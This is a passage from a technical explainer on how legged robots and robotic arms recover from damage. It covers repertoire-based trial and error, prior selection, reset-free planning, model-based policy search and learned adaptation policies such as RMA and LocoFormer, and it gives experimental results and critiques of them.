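| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Acquisition score | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Prediction after C measures 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

All three gaits are equally uncertain at first, so the software tests A, which has the highest simulated speed. A is 0.20 slower than in simulation. The prediction for B drops by about 80% of that difference, from 0.28 to 0.12, and the prediction for C drops by 10% of it, from 0.20 to 0.18. The best measured speed is now 0.10, below the 0.162 needed to stop. The software tests C next, although C was the slowest in simulation.

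C measures 0.19. The highest remaining prediction is also 0.19, and 90% of that is 0.171, so the search stops and the robot keeps C without trying B. If the software had tried the gaits in order of simulated speed, B would have been second.

The search could still have missed a better gait. B's standard deviation is 0.60 at the end, but the stopping rule uses only predicted means. B might have reached 0.28 metres per second if it did not depend on the damaged part. Stopping early carries this risk but saves trials. Multiplied by 0.05, the standard deviations act as a small bonus for gaits unlike those already tested. They are too large to be realistic estimates of error, since the fastest simulated gait reaches only about 0.40 metres per second.

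### Results on the physical hexapod

Cully and colleagues tested six conditions on the real robot. For each condition, they ran the search five times with each of eight independently built repertoires, which makes 240 runs. The table shows median speeds in metres per second, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The reference is the conventional hand-designed gait, which does not adapt.

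| Condition | After adaptation | Reference gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 (0.26–0.36) | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 (0.18–0.31) | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 (0.12–0.24) | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 (0.21–0.33) | 0.12 |

With one leg missing, the robot walked five times as fast as it did with the reference gait. Part of this advantage comes from starting with better gaits, as the undamaged robot also walked a third faster than it did with the reference gait. The robot kept about two thirds of its undamaged speed of 0.32 after losing one leg and about half after losing two.

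In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The 95th percentile was 16 trials and 134 seconds. The claim in the paper's abstract of adaptation "in less than two minutes" is true of a typical run but not of the slowest ones. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials.

The undamaged and repaired robots also needed a search, though a shorter one of about three trials. Even without damage, the gaits that were fastest in simulation did not always work as well on the real robot.

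### Where the gain comes from

Cully and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter, a procedure called *ablation*. They did this in simulation because running so many poor gaits on the physical robot would have taken months and repeatedly broken it. Each simulated robot was missing one of its six legs. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

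| Search method | 17 trials | 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the repertoire, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the repertoire | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation over all 36 parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient over all 36 parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Policy gradient is a local search that makes small changes to a gait to estimate which direction improves it. Each estimate took 15 trials, so a budget of 17 allowed only one step.

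About three quarters of the total improvement in speed came from the repertoire. Replacing Bayesian optimisation over all 36 parameters with random picks from the repertoire raised the speed from 0.04 to 0.21. Even 150 trials over the raw parameters reached only 0.08. Within the repertoire, adding the simulated speeds raised the result of Bayesian optimisation from 0.20 to 0.26.

The ablation would have been more useful with a variant that tried the gaits in order of simulated speed without a Gaussian process. Without one, the results do not show how well the robot would adapt using the simulated speeds alone. The tests also favoured the simulated speeds, because the same simulator produced both the repertoire and the trials on the damaged robot. The researchers added random measurement errors and lowered the speeds by 5% on average, but a real robot can differ from its simulator in more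 systematic ways.

The repertoire may not need two weeks of computing. The tests of different descriptors used repertoires built with 3 million simulations instead of 40 million. With leg contacts as the descriptor, the damaged robots reached a median of 0.241 metres per second after 17 trials, compared with 0.26 (about 8% faster) when the repertoire was built with 40 million simulations.

A search can do without a repertoire if, like Zhang's, it only adjusts the timing of a gait that still partly works.

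### Why a simulation of the intact robot is useful

*Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* notes that a simulation of the intact robot remains useful after damage because some gaits, typically those that do not rely on the broken part, still work about as well as before.

The hexapod results fit this explanation. When the robot lost its middle left leg, the repertoire predicted high speeds across large areas of the grid. Most of those predictions fell as trials failed. Many of the gaits still predicted to be fast came from the part of the grid where that leg touches the ground least. The software had no information about which leg was missing, and nobody had prepared a gait for that fault.

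This also suggests why so many descriptors worked. A varied enough set of gaits is likely to include some that make little use of any given leg, even if the designers didn't choose to vary leg contact. The assumption is weaker for changes that affect every gait, such as a slippery floor, though gaits may still differ in how much they depend on grip. The press material says that the university waxed the laboratory floor the day before an important visit, that the robot's usual gait then failed, and that the adaptation software found another within a few minutes. This is an anecdote with no measurements, but it shows how a repertoire built for one purpose can help with a different change.

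Even without damage, a simulator's predictions differ from the real system's behaviour, a difference called the *reality gap*. In Cully and colleagues' comparison of MAP-Elites with random sampling, the fastest simulated gait reached about 0.40 metres per second. On the real, undamaged robot, the search ended with a median of 0.32 metres per second. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the simulator overestimated the speed of at least some of the fastest gaits.

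After damage, the Gaussian process corrects for the reality gap and the damage together. It cannot separate their effects, but choosing a gait does not require separating them. If a gait is slower than predicted, the search lowers its predictions for similar gaits, whether the cause is a missing leg or a badly simulated foot. A designer who wanted to improve the simulator would need to know the cause.

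A different approach is to simulate the damage. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that optimises a new gait for a particular fault in simulation, then runs the best result on a real hexapod. With one leg missing, the robot turned by 64 degrees over the test using its old gait and by 13 degrees using the new one. Its forward travel rose from about 27 to 67 centimetres. With two legs missing, it travelled only 28 centimetres forward and turned by almost 20 degrees. The real robot generally turned more than the simulated one, which the paper attributes to loose leg joints, an unbalanced centre of mass and modelling errors.

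This approach can produce gaits that no existing repertoire contains. But the simulation has to include the right fault, so someone must diagnose the damage first. Intelligent Trial and Error doesn't need a diagnosis, but it can only use gaits it has already stored.

### Damage that the repertoire does not cover

That limit appeared in tests on an eight-jointed robotic arm that must drop a ball into a bin. The arm's repertoire contains one posture for each of about 11,000 gripper positions. MAP-Elites selected for postures in which all the joints bend by similar amounts, without regard to any particular bin. Once the bin's location is known, each posture's predicted performance is calculated from the distance between its stored gripper position and the bin alone, with shorter distances scoring higher. The same repertoire therefore works for bins in different places.

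Cully and colleagues tested 14 kinds of damage on the physical arm, using 15 repertoires for each. Joints were stuck at 45 degrees, offset by 45 degrees, or both. In 12 of the 14 cases, every run brought the gripper within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre, and the median number of trials was below 11. In the other two cases, only 60% and 80% of the runs succeeded. Standard Bayesian optimisation without a repertoire succeeded less often in both of these cases, although in one its median accuracy after the full set of trials was better.

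In the two difficult cases, the commands that would have worked on the damaged arm were too different from anything in the repertoire. Changing the acquisition function or stopping rule can't fix this, because the search can only select stored behaviours. The researchers mainly blame their simple descriptor, which records where the gripper ends up and not how the arm gets there. Two very different postures that reach the same place fall in the same cell, and MAP-Elites keeps only one of them, even though the discarded posture may be the only one that still works after a joint jams.

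The press material says that the arm "always figured out a way to perform its task", but the success rates of 60% and 80% contradict this. It also says, more carefully, that a robot can adapt to any damage as long as some way of carrying out the mission still exists. This is still too broad, because the repertoire must also contain a behaviour that works.

Cully and colleagues built the hexapod's repertoire on flat ground and then tested it on simulated slopes from 20 degrees downhill to 20 degrees uphill. On slopes of up to 10 degrees, uphill or downhill, robots with a missing leg found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 trials. On steeper slopes, the search took longer and the gaits were slower, but the median result was still better than the reference gait on every slope.

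The researchers attribute the decline more to the robot's controller and limited sensors than to the search. The controller holds the lower part of each leg at a fixed angle to the body, so the robot cannot keep its legs vertical on a slope, and its feet slip. A larger repertoire made with the same controller would have the same restriction. To handle steep slopes, the designers would have to change the kinds of movement that MAP-Elites can generate.

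### Choosing among several repertoires

Designers can often think of several conditions a robot might meet, even if they cannot predict which one. They could build one repertoire for flat ground, another for stairs and others for missing legs. The robot then has to work out which repertoire's predictions to trust. It might recognise stairs with a camera, but it would have trouble judging how slippery a floor is or whether long grass hides a step.

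A poor prior can mislead the search. If the predicted speeds are much too high, every tested gait falls short of its prediction and the search keeps moving on to untested ones. If they are much too low, the first decent gait looks excellent by comparison and the search stays near it. Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search*, proposed using trial results to choose between repertoires.

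Their method runs one Gaussian process for each repertoire. After every trial, it calculates how probable the measured results would be under each one. For repertoire $j$, this *likelihood* is

$$L_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^t\,|\tilde{K}|}}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{p}_j)^\top \tilde{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{p}_j)\right)$$

where $\tilde{K} = K + \sigma_n^2 I$ and $\mathbf{p}_j$ holds the repertoire's predictions for the gaits tested so far. The closer the predictions are to the measurements, the higher the likelihood.

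Choosing the repertoire with the highest likelihood might seem sufficient, but it tends to favour pessimism. The first few trials usually go badly, and a repertoire that predicts failure for every gait will match them well. It gives no help in finding a gait that works. Pautrat and colleagues therefore multiply the likelihood by the expected improvement of each candidate:

$$\mathrm{score}_j(x) = L_j \times \mathrm{EI}_j(x)$$

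The robot tests the candidate with the highest score across all the repertoires. They call this rule *most likely expected improvement*.

Suppose a robot walks at 0.10 metres per second with the first gait it tries, and three repertoires are available. Suppose also that every prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1, that there is no measurement noise, and that the best untested gait in each repertoire is unrelated to the one tested. The table gives likelihoods relative to that of a perfect match.

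| Repertoire | Predicted speed of the tested gait | Relative likelihood | Best prediction for an untested gait | Expected improvement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact robot | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.201 | 0.027 |
| Missing leg | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Nothing works well | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Multiplying expected improvement by likelihood selects the repertoire for a missing leg, which explains the first result almost as well as the pessimistic repertoire does and also contains a promising gait to try. Expected improvement alone would select the intact robot's repertoire, even though it badly overestimated how well the first gait would work, and likelihood alone would select the pessimistic one.

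### Tests of prior selection

Pautrat and colleagues first tested this rule on a simulated arm with five joints that had to touch a target. Ten priors were available, nine based on reaching other targets and one with no information. The first three trials were random, and the rule chose the rest. The arm came within 15 centimetres of the target after 7 or 8 trials in total. Bayesian optimisation without prior information needed more than 20 trials, as did a version that picked a prior at random each time.

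The researchers then tested a simulated hexapod on stairs. The repertoires covered flat ground and three kinds of stairs, with steps 4, 5 and 7.5 centimetres high. Within five trials, the rule found better gaits than a search that had only a flat-ground repertoire. It still did so when they removed the repertoires for the stairs the robot faced, so the repertoires did not need to include an exact match.

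On the hardest stairs, the rule beat even a search that had been given a repertoire for those stairs. The rule had five repertoires for the same stairs, plus fifteen for other conditions, while the competing search had one. Repertoires built for identical conditions differ in quality because MAP-Elites works partly at random, so some of the improvement came from having more gaits to choose from. The rule also beat random selection, which is a more informative comparison because both methods had the same repertoires.

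For damage on flat ground, the rule's benefit depended on whether the collection included a repertoire for the robot's fault. When it did, the rule found faster gaits than a search using only the intact robot's repertoire. When the simulated robot had two shortened legs, which none of the repertoires represented, the two methods performed about equally well. The intact robot's repertoire was already a useful starting point, as the earlier hexapod experiments had shown.

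Pautrat and colleagues also tested a physical hexapod, with 105 repertoires and ten trials of ten seconds each. The rule outperformed the single repertoire both after the robot lost a rear leg, which the repertoires covered, and after a rear leg was shortened, which they did not cover. With only five runs per condition, the size of the advantage is uncertain. Each repertoire took 24 hours to prepare on a 16-core computer, so all 105 would take 105 days on one machine, although separate machines can prepare them in parallel.

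### Selecting repertoires for movement towards a goal

*Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) applies prior selection to a robot that has to reach a destination. The method, APROL (Adaptive Prior selection for Repertoire-based Online Learning), uses repertoires of short movements that take the robot to different places, such as a step forward or a turn to the right, instead of many ways to walk straight ahead.

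For each repertoire, a Gaussian process predicts where a movement will actually take the robot, given where that movement took it in simulation. If a damaged leg makes a forward movement veer to the right, the model can learn this, and the robot can use that movement to turn right.

A path planner supplies the next point to reach. APROL then chooses the movement with the highest product of two numbers: the probability density of reaching that point with the movement, and a score for the repertoire it comes from. The repertoire's score depends on how closely its simulated movements have matched the real ones. After a movement, the closeness is

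$$\psi = \exp\left(-c\,\lVert \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}} \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real displacements and $c$ is a positive constant. A perfect match gives 1. The repertoire's score is its average closeness plus a bonus for having had few tries:

$$\bar{\psi} + m\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of movements taken from that repertoire, $n$ is the number of all movements so far, and $m$ sets the size of the bonus. APROL scales these scores so that they add up to 1 across the repertoires. The bonus stops the robot from settling on a repertoire after one lucky match. The method of Pautrat and colleagues needs no such bonus because each trial updates the likelihood of every repertoire, whereas in APROL a movement changes the average closeness only of the repertoire it came from.

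For a simulated hexapod, Kaushik and colleagues defined 108 combinations of leg damage and floor friction and built repertoires for 57 chosen at random. In tests, they excluded any repertoire that matched the robot's condition exactly. Over 40 runs, APROL reached the goal about as quickly as a version given a single repertoire known to be close to the real condition. It was faster than methods with one randomly chosen repertoire and a version that could switch repertoires but not correct their predictions. This suggests that selecting a repertoire and correcting its predictions both contributed.

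In a second simulated test, a robotic arm pushed objects of unknown shape. It had repertoires for other objects but not for the one it was pushing. With a triangular object and with a bar, APROL again did about as well as a method that started with a closely matching repertoire. Learning to correct the predictions made a clear difference for the bar.

Using APROL, a physical hexapod with a blocked leg got past an obstacle and reached its goal within 30 steps in all eight runs. In the best reported case, it recovered 88% of the intact robot's capability, measured by the time needed to reach the goal. The physical test didn't compare APROL with other adaptation methods, so the evidence that it outperforms them comes from simulation.

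Preparing more repertoires makes it more likely that one resembles the real condition, but the robot then spends more time finding out which to trust. In a run of 30 steps, it could not try all 57 repertoires even once. Kaushik and colleagues also note that their models assume a movement has the same effect whatever state the robot is in. This is roughly true for the hexapod because its joints return to a standard position between movements, but the effect of a robotic arm's movement often depends on the arm's current posture.

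### Recent work with smaller collections

Intelligent Trial and Error is still a common point of comparison. *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (2025) cites it, together with MAP-Elites, for adapting hexapods to various leg failures. According to the same paper, most research on evolving gaits has neglected robots whose bodies change during use. Researchers have evolved gaits for many kinds of legged robot, but usually with the body intact.

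Kim's 2026 hexapod study uses 24 candidate gaits, a much smaller collection than Cully's. With so few gaits, the descriptor does not need a separate grid-filling search. The surrogate used for comparison describes each gait with seven numbers. Three are gait parameters, and the other four come from the planned pattern of footfalls, for example how unevenly the left and right legs support the body. Software can calculate these four directly from the motor commands.

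That surrogate selects gaits by upper confidence bound, as Cully's software does, but always runs all ten trials, whereas Kim's own method can stop early. Some of the difference between the two over the whole recovery period may therefore come from the stopping rule and not from the choice of gaits. Kim fixed both methods before running the final tests, which used new floor friction levels, new failure times and damage to legs that had not been damaged during development. This guards against tuning a small collection to the faults it will later be tested on, but all of the tests were in simulation.

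## Adapting while the task is under way

With Intelligent Trial and Error, the robot interrupts its task, tests gaits until one is good enough, and then resumes the task. Every trial has to begin from the same starting state. In a laboratory, someone can carry the robot back each time, but a robot in a damaged power station would have to return on its own, using legs it is still learning to control. Even if it manages this, the trials don't bring it any closer to its destination.

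Adapting during a task is also difficult because the robot has to account for its surroundings. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues give the example of a damaged robot facing a wall. The robot should try movements that take it backwards, but a search for the fastest forward gait does not take the wall into account.

*Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* compares adapting during a task to a wounded animal learning to walk again on its way back to its nest. A robot can do something similar if it records where each trial movement takes it, because that record is useful for any destination, while a score such as forward speed is useful for only one task. The movement itself can also bring the robot closer to its goal. In simulation, a hexapod missing its middle right leg reached a target in fewer movements when it learned on the way than when it first learned to walk in four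 directions.

### Reset-free Trial-and-Error

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues developed this idea into a method called *Reset-free Trial-and-Error*. Its repertoire, like that of the later method APROL, consists of short movements that take the robot to different places. MAP-Elites fills a grid in which each cell stands for a position the robot can reach in three seconds. If several movements end in the same cell, it keeps the one whose final heading best fits a smooth arc from the starting point. For the hexapod, 100,000 simulations produced about 1,500 movements.

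After damage, the robot repeats a short loop:

1. Gaussian processes correct the simulated displacement of each stored movement, with separate processes for forward distance, sideways distance and turning.
2. A planner looks for a sequence of movements that reaches the target without hitting an obstacle.
3. The robot makes the first movement in the sequence and measures where it ends up.
4. The software refits the Gaussian processes, drops the rest of the plan and plans again from the new position.

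The planner uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that also helped AlphaGo choose its moves in Go. It builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the robot's current position. Each branch is a movement, and the Gaussian processes predict the position it leads to. Because these predictions are uncertain, the planner draws several possible positions for the same movement. From each new position, it simulates further random movements to estimate roughly how good that position is, then averages the result into the value of every branch leading there.

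To decide which movement $a$ to explore next from position $s$, the software compares

$$\frac{R(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the total reward found so far after making that movement, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $n(s)$ is the number of visits to that position. Like APROL's score for repertoires, this is an average result plus a bonus for having had few tries. All of this exploration happens in the computer, so a bad choice costs only computing time.

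With 1,500 movements available at every step, the tree would grow too quickly, so the software first finds a rough route on a coarse map. When it needs a new branch, it draws 100 random movements from the repertoire and adds the one whose predicted direction best follows that route.

The planner gives 100 points for reaching the target and subtracts 1,000 for a collision. It also reduces later rewards by 10% per movement. Suppose one more movement would reach the target but has a 5% chance of hitting an obstacle. Its average value is $0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 1000 = 45$. A safe route that takes seven movements longer is worth $0.9^7 \times 100 \approx 48$, so the planner chooses the detour. The robot therefore keeps its distance from obstacles while its movements are hard to predict, and can take shorter routes once its predictions improve.

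### How much the robots recovered

The first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot whose right wheel turned at half the commanded speed. The robot had to visit 30 targets in turn, and Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues repeated the test 50 times. The intact robot needed about 14 movements per target. The damaged robot needed 22 with Reset-free Trial-and-Error and 32 with the same planner but no correction to the repertoire. It needed 26 with a third method, which had no repertoire and learned the effects of the raw wheel speeds from scratch, so the repertoire helped even on this simple robot.

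On a simulated hexapod, the method without a repertoire had to learn the effects of 36 gait parameters and never reached a target within the allowed 100 movements. The table shows how much of the intact robot's performance the other two methods recovered, measured as the intact robot's movements per target divided by the damaged robot's. Each range covers flat and rough ground and two separately built repertoires.

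| Damage | With corrected predictions | With uncorrected predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle leg shortened | 74–80% | 64–68% |
| Back leg shortened | 59–75% | 50–68% |
| Back leg shortened and middle leg missing | 52–61% | 38–44% |

Correcting the predictions helped in all twelve cases. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues write that the robot "almost always" recovered more than 60% of its capability, but by their figures it did so in only nine of the twelve. The correction helped most when the damage was most severe. In a typical case of such damage, after the first few targets, the robot with corrected predictions walked for about 30 seconds to reach each target, while the robot with uncorrected predictions still needed 50 to 60.

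The researchers then removed the middle right leg of a physical hexapod and ran it five times in each of two arenas, one with an obstacle in the middle. The targets were 2.8 metres apart. In one arena, the robot needed a median of 28 movements per target without corrected predictions and 13 with them, a reduction by a factor of 2.2. In the other, it needed 25 and 18, a factor of 1.4. In simulation, the factor had been at most 1.6. The researchers attribute the larger benefit to the reality gap.

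Nobody had to reposition the robot during these tests, but it still depended on a map of the obstacles and on cameras around the arena that tracked its position. Planning each movement took up to a minute, so thirteen movements, which take 39 seconds of walking, could involve more than ten minutes of pauses. The time to compute Gaussian process predictions also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which limits a run to a few hundred movements unless the software discards old data.

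### Learning a model of the dynamics

Reset-free Trial-and-Error records one displacement for every three seconds of walking, but a robot's sensors produce much more information in that time. *Model-based policy search* uses this extra information to learn a model of the robot's dynamics, then searches for a good policy using that model.

*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) introduced a method of this kind called Black-DROPS. After each trial, it fits Gaussian processes to every transition recorded so far, searches for the policy that does best in simulated runs of that model, and tests this policy on the robot. For a hexapod that receives a new command every tenth of a second, a four-second walk gives 40 transitions. Each one records the changes in 48 numbers: the angles and velocities of 18 joints, plus the position, orientation and motion of the body. Bayesian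 optimisation over gaits would use only the speed of the same walk. Successive transitions are similar, so 40 of them contain less information than 40 independent measurements, but still far more than a single speed.

A dynamics model also makes it practical to search over complicated policies, because the search runs in the computer. In five or six trials, Black-DROPS trained a neural network with 134 parameters to control a physical robotic arm. On a standard problem where a moving cart must swing a pole upright, it needed less than 20 seconds of interaction, while leading methods that do not learn a model needed more than 500.

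Model-based search is difficult when the state is large. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note in their survey that it depends much less than Bayesian optimisation on the number of policy parameters, but that practical methods exist only for relatively small states and sets of actions. The hexapod's model would need 48 Gaussian processes, one for each number in the state, and each would take 66 inputs, the 48 state values and 18 motor commands. The amount of data needed for a good model usually grows exponentially with the size of the state. Errors also build up over a simulated run because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

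Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics*, put the practical limit at 10 to 15 state and action dimensions combined. In their preliminary simulations, Black-DROPS found no working hexapod gait even after several minutes of interaction. They therefore gave it a simulator to start from:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + M(s_t, a_t; \theta) + g(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

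Here $s_t$ is the robot's state at time step $t$, $a_t$ is its action and $w_t$ is noise. The simulator $M$ predicts the change in state, and the Gaussian processes learn only the remaining error, $g$. The simulator has adjustable settings, $\theta$. The hexapod's simulator had seven, one for the intact robot and one for each possible missing leg. The software fits the Gaussian processes under each setting and keeps the setting that makes the recorded transitions most likely.

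Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret tested the two corrections separately and together on a simulated two-link arm that had to swing up and balance using only a motor at its base. Adjusting the simulator's masses and lengths worked well except when the simulator had the wrong friction, which the software could not adjust. Keeping the simulator fixed and learning its errors worked well except when the simulator's second link was half its true length. Combining the corrections solved the task in every case. Intelligent Trial and Error did not solve it reliably. Balancing an unstable arm needs precise settings that a repertoire is unlikely to contain.

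### A comparison with repertoire search

Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret also compared their method with Intelligent Trial and Error on a physical hexapod, running each method five times in each condition. With a rear leg missing, the robot walked effectively after 16 to 30 seconds of interaction using their method. By the eighth trial, its median speed was 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.15 using Intelligent Trial and Error. The latter method also chose gaits that made the robot fall more often.

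This fault was difficult for the repertoire because most of the intact robot's fast gaits rely on the rear legs. The adjustable simulator could also represent this fault, so some of the model-based method's advantage may come from having a missing leg included in advance as a possibility. But the model-based method was faster on the intact robot too. It reached about 0.22 metres per second in less than 30 seconds, while the repertoire search barely improved on its first gait. The intact robot had no fault to identify, so this gain came mainly from learning the simulator's errors and searching the full range of gaits.

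The times in this comparison count only the robot's movements. On the two-part arm, one run of the combined method took around 24 hours on a 16-core computer. Black-DROPS makes better use of each trial, but it still resets the robot to its starting state before each one.

### Inferring the conditions from recent movement

A robot that starts to slip has no time for trials or a long calculation. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) proposed Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method that does all the learning in simulation beforehand. A command moves the legs differently on ice, in mud or under a heavy load, so the method uses the difference between what the robot commanded and what its sensors recorded as a clue to the conditions.

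Training has two stages:

1. The simulator varies friction, load, motor strength and terrain. A policy learns to walk while receiving a summary of the true conditions, eight numbers that a neural network computes from 17 physical values. The policy and this network train together, so the summary keeps only what matters for choosing actions.
2. A second network learns to estimate the same eight numbers without access to the true conditions. Its inputs are the robot's states and actions over the previous half second:

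$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(s_{t-50},\dots,s_{t-1},\,a_{t-50},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{z}_t$ is the estimated summary and $\phi$ is the second network. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{z}_t$ and the true summary. During this stage the simulated robot walks using the estimates, even when they are poor. Otherwise the training data would contain only smooth walking, with no examples of recovering from the network's mistakes.

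The two stages took about 27 hours on a desktop machine with one graphics processor. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy sends new commands a hundred times a second. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and the system does not score or choose among alternative gaits. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses a longer history of about two seconds for two-legged robots.

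Kumar and colleagues tested RMA on a small four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without any further training. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass in every trial, an oily plastic sheet in 90% of trials and piles of cement or pebbles in 80%. It walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had never included stairs. It could also usually carry 12 kilograms, which is its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. With the second network switched off, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but didn't move forward. The indoor results come from only five trials per task.

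In simulation, the researchers compared several ways of dealing with unknown conditions:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy trained for all conditions, without adaptation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical values themselves | 56.5% |
| Searching for the best eight-number summary | 41.7% |

RMA came within three percentage points of a policy that knew the true conditions, so few of its failures came from inferring those conditions imperfectly. A policy that explicitly estimated friction, load and the other conditions did worse than one that didn't adapt at all. Different combinations of these values can affect the robot's movement in the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart, and a policy doesn't need to distinguish them if they require the same action.

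The search collected 40,000 samples under the test conditions and still came last. However, those conditions changed about once a second on average, so each result was soon out of date. A search would do better with a permanent change, such as a broken leg, but none of the tests included a missing leg. The simulated conditions also went only slightly beyond the training range, with loads of up to 7 kilograms instead of 6, for example. The real-world tests are better evidence of how far beyond that range the method can work.

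### One policy for many bodies

RMA was trained for one robot, and half a second of history is too short to work out how an unfamiliar body moves. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the approach to many bodies. They used software to generate about 100,000 random robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and trained a single policy to control them all. The policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and can use up to 18 seconds of history.

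The memory persists after a fall. In training, a simulated robot has a random amount of time to make any number of attempts before a final one. The software then adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over all the attempts, not the reward from each one separately. An early fall can therefore be worthwhile if the robot learns from it how to walk in the next attempt. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which training teaches a system how to adapt. In another form, training finds starting weights that a few updates can adapt to new conditions, but Kumar and colleagues note that those updates still require several runs on the real robot. LocoFormer adapts without changing its weights after training, which Liu and colleagues compare to a language model learning a new task from its prompt.

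LocoFormer tested its policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score was the average distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received a description of the robot's body but had a much shorter memory scored 0.78.

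Most of the robots already performed well, so they had little room to improve. Practice helped most with the TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. It fell in early attempts and then learned to stay upright.

Liu and colleagues also changed or damaged several physical robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it began to walk, and it went back to rolling once they released the wheels. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell at first and walked on its third attempt.

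These demonstrations show that the policy can recover from such faults, but they don't include success rates, so it is unclear how often it does. None of the training robots had only three working legs, so the locked knee was a new situation. But the policy had learned to handle so many shapes, weights and motor strengths that it may already have learned most of what it needed to recover.

Liu and colleagues, who work at the robotics company Skild AI, hope the same method will produce *foundation models*, broadly trained models that many robots can share, for other robotic skills. So far they have applied it only to locomotion. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for a single robot, and it depended on a hand-built generator of realistic robot bodies. A generator for other skills, such as handling objects, might be harder to design.

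### When to infer and when to search

Inference from recent history is the better first response to a change that resembles something in training, because it takes seconds and needs no separate trials. With Cully's repertoire search, a robot took about a minute to recover from damage, and Kumar and colleagues point out that even a few minutes of walking with an unsuitable policy could damage a robot. On an oily floor, conditions may change again before a search finishes.

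It is harder to say where inference stops working. RMA carried twice the load it had trained with, and LocoFormer walked on three legs, so these policies can handle some conditions outside their training. But a search tests each candidate behaviour to find out how well it works, whereas neither policy measures whether its current behaviour is good enough or keeps the best one found so far to fall back on. If the policy infers the conditions incorrectly, it may continue with an unsuitable gait.

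Intelligent Trial and Error and Reset-free Trial-and-Error can choose only from behaviours they have stored. Black-DROPS can construct a new gait after the damage, which probably contributed to its higher speeds on the physical hexapod. But it needs a usable simulator, resets and a lot of computation.

The two direct comparisons cover different situations. Kumar and colleagues compared inference with a search while conditions kept changing, and Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret compared two kinds of search after lasting damage. Neither shows whether a policy like LocoFormer would beat a repertoire search on a robot that has permanently lost a leg.

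A robot could also use both approaches, relying on inference at first and beginning a search only if its measured speed stayed low for several seconds. The search could adjust RMA's eight-number summary instead of the 36 parameters of a gait. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that used Bayesian optimisation to tune such a summary. Their own test of this kind of search went badly under changing conditions, but a permanent fault would give the search a fixed target. It could still find only behaviours that the policy had learned in simulation. If none suited the fault, the robot would have to search over the gait's own parameters.

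## When physical trials are cheap, valid and safe

Every search described so far relies on three conditions: the operator has the resources to run the trials, trial scores predict how well the chosen behaviour will perform in deployment, and a bad trial does no lasting harm. These conditions are easy to overlook because laboratory experiments usually meet them. If a system fails to meet one, a better surrogate may not make up for it.

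### The cost of one trial

Cully and colleagues found that the median trial on their hexapod took 8.03 seconds, of which the robot spent only five walking.

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Getting the robot into its starting posture | 0.5–1 |
| Walking | 5 |
| Standing still before the final measurement | 0.5–1 |
| Calculating the distance walked | 1–2 |

Choosing the next gait added a fraction of a second. Even a search that used all 20 permitted trials would take less than three minutes.

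Trials take this little effort partly because the robot measures its own progress with its depth camera. When the researchers checked 40 gaits by hand, the median automatic measurement was 2.2% lower than the manual one. For a gait of 0.24 metres per second, that is an error of about 0.005 metres per second, far smaller than the difference between a good gait and a bad one.

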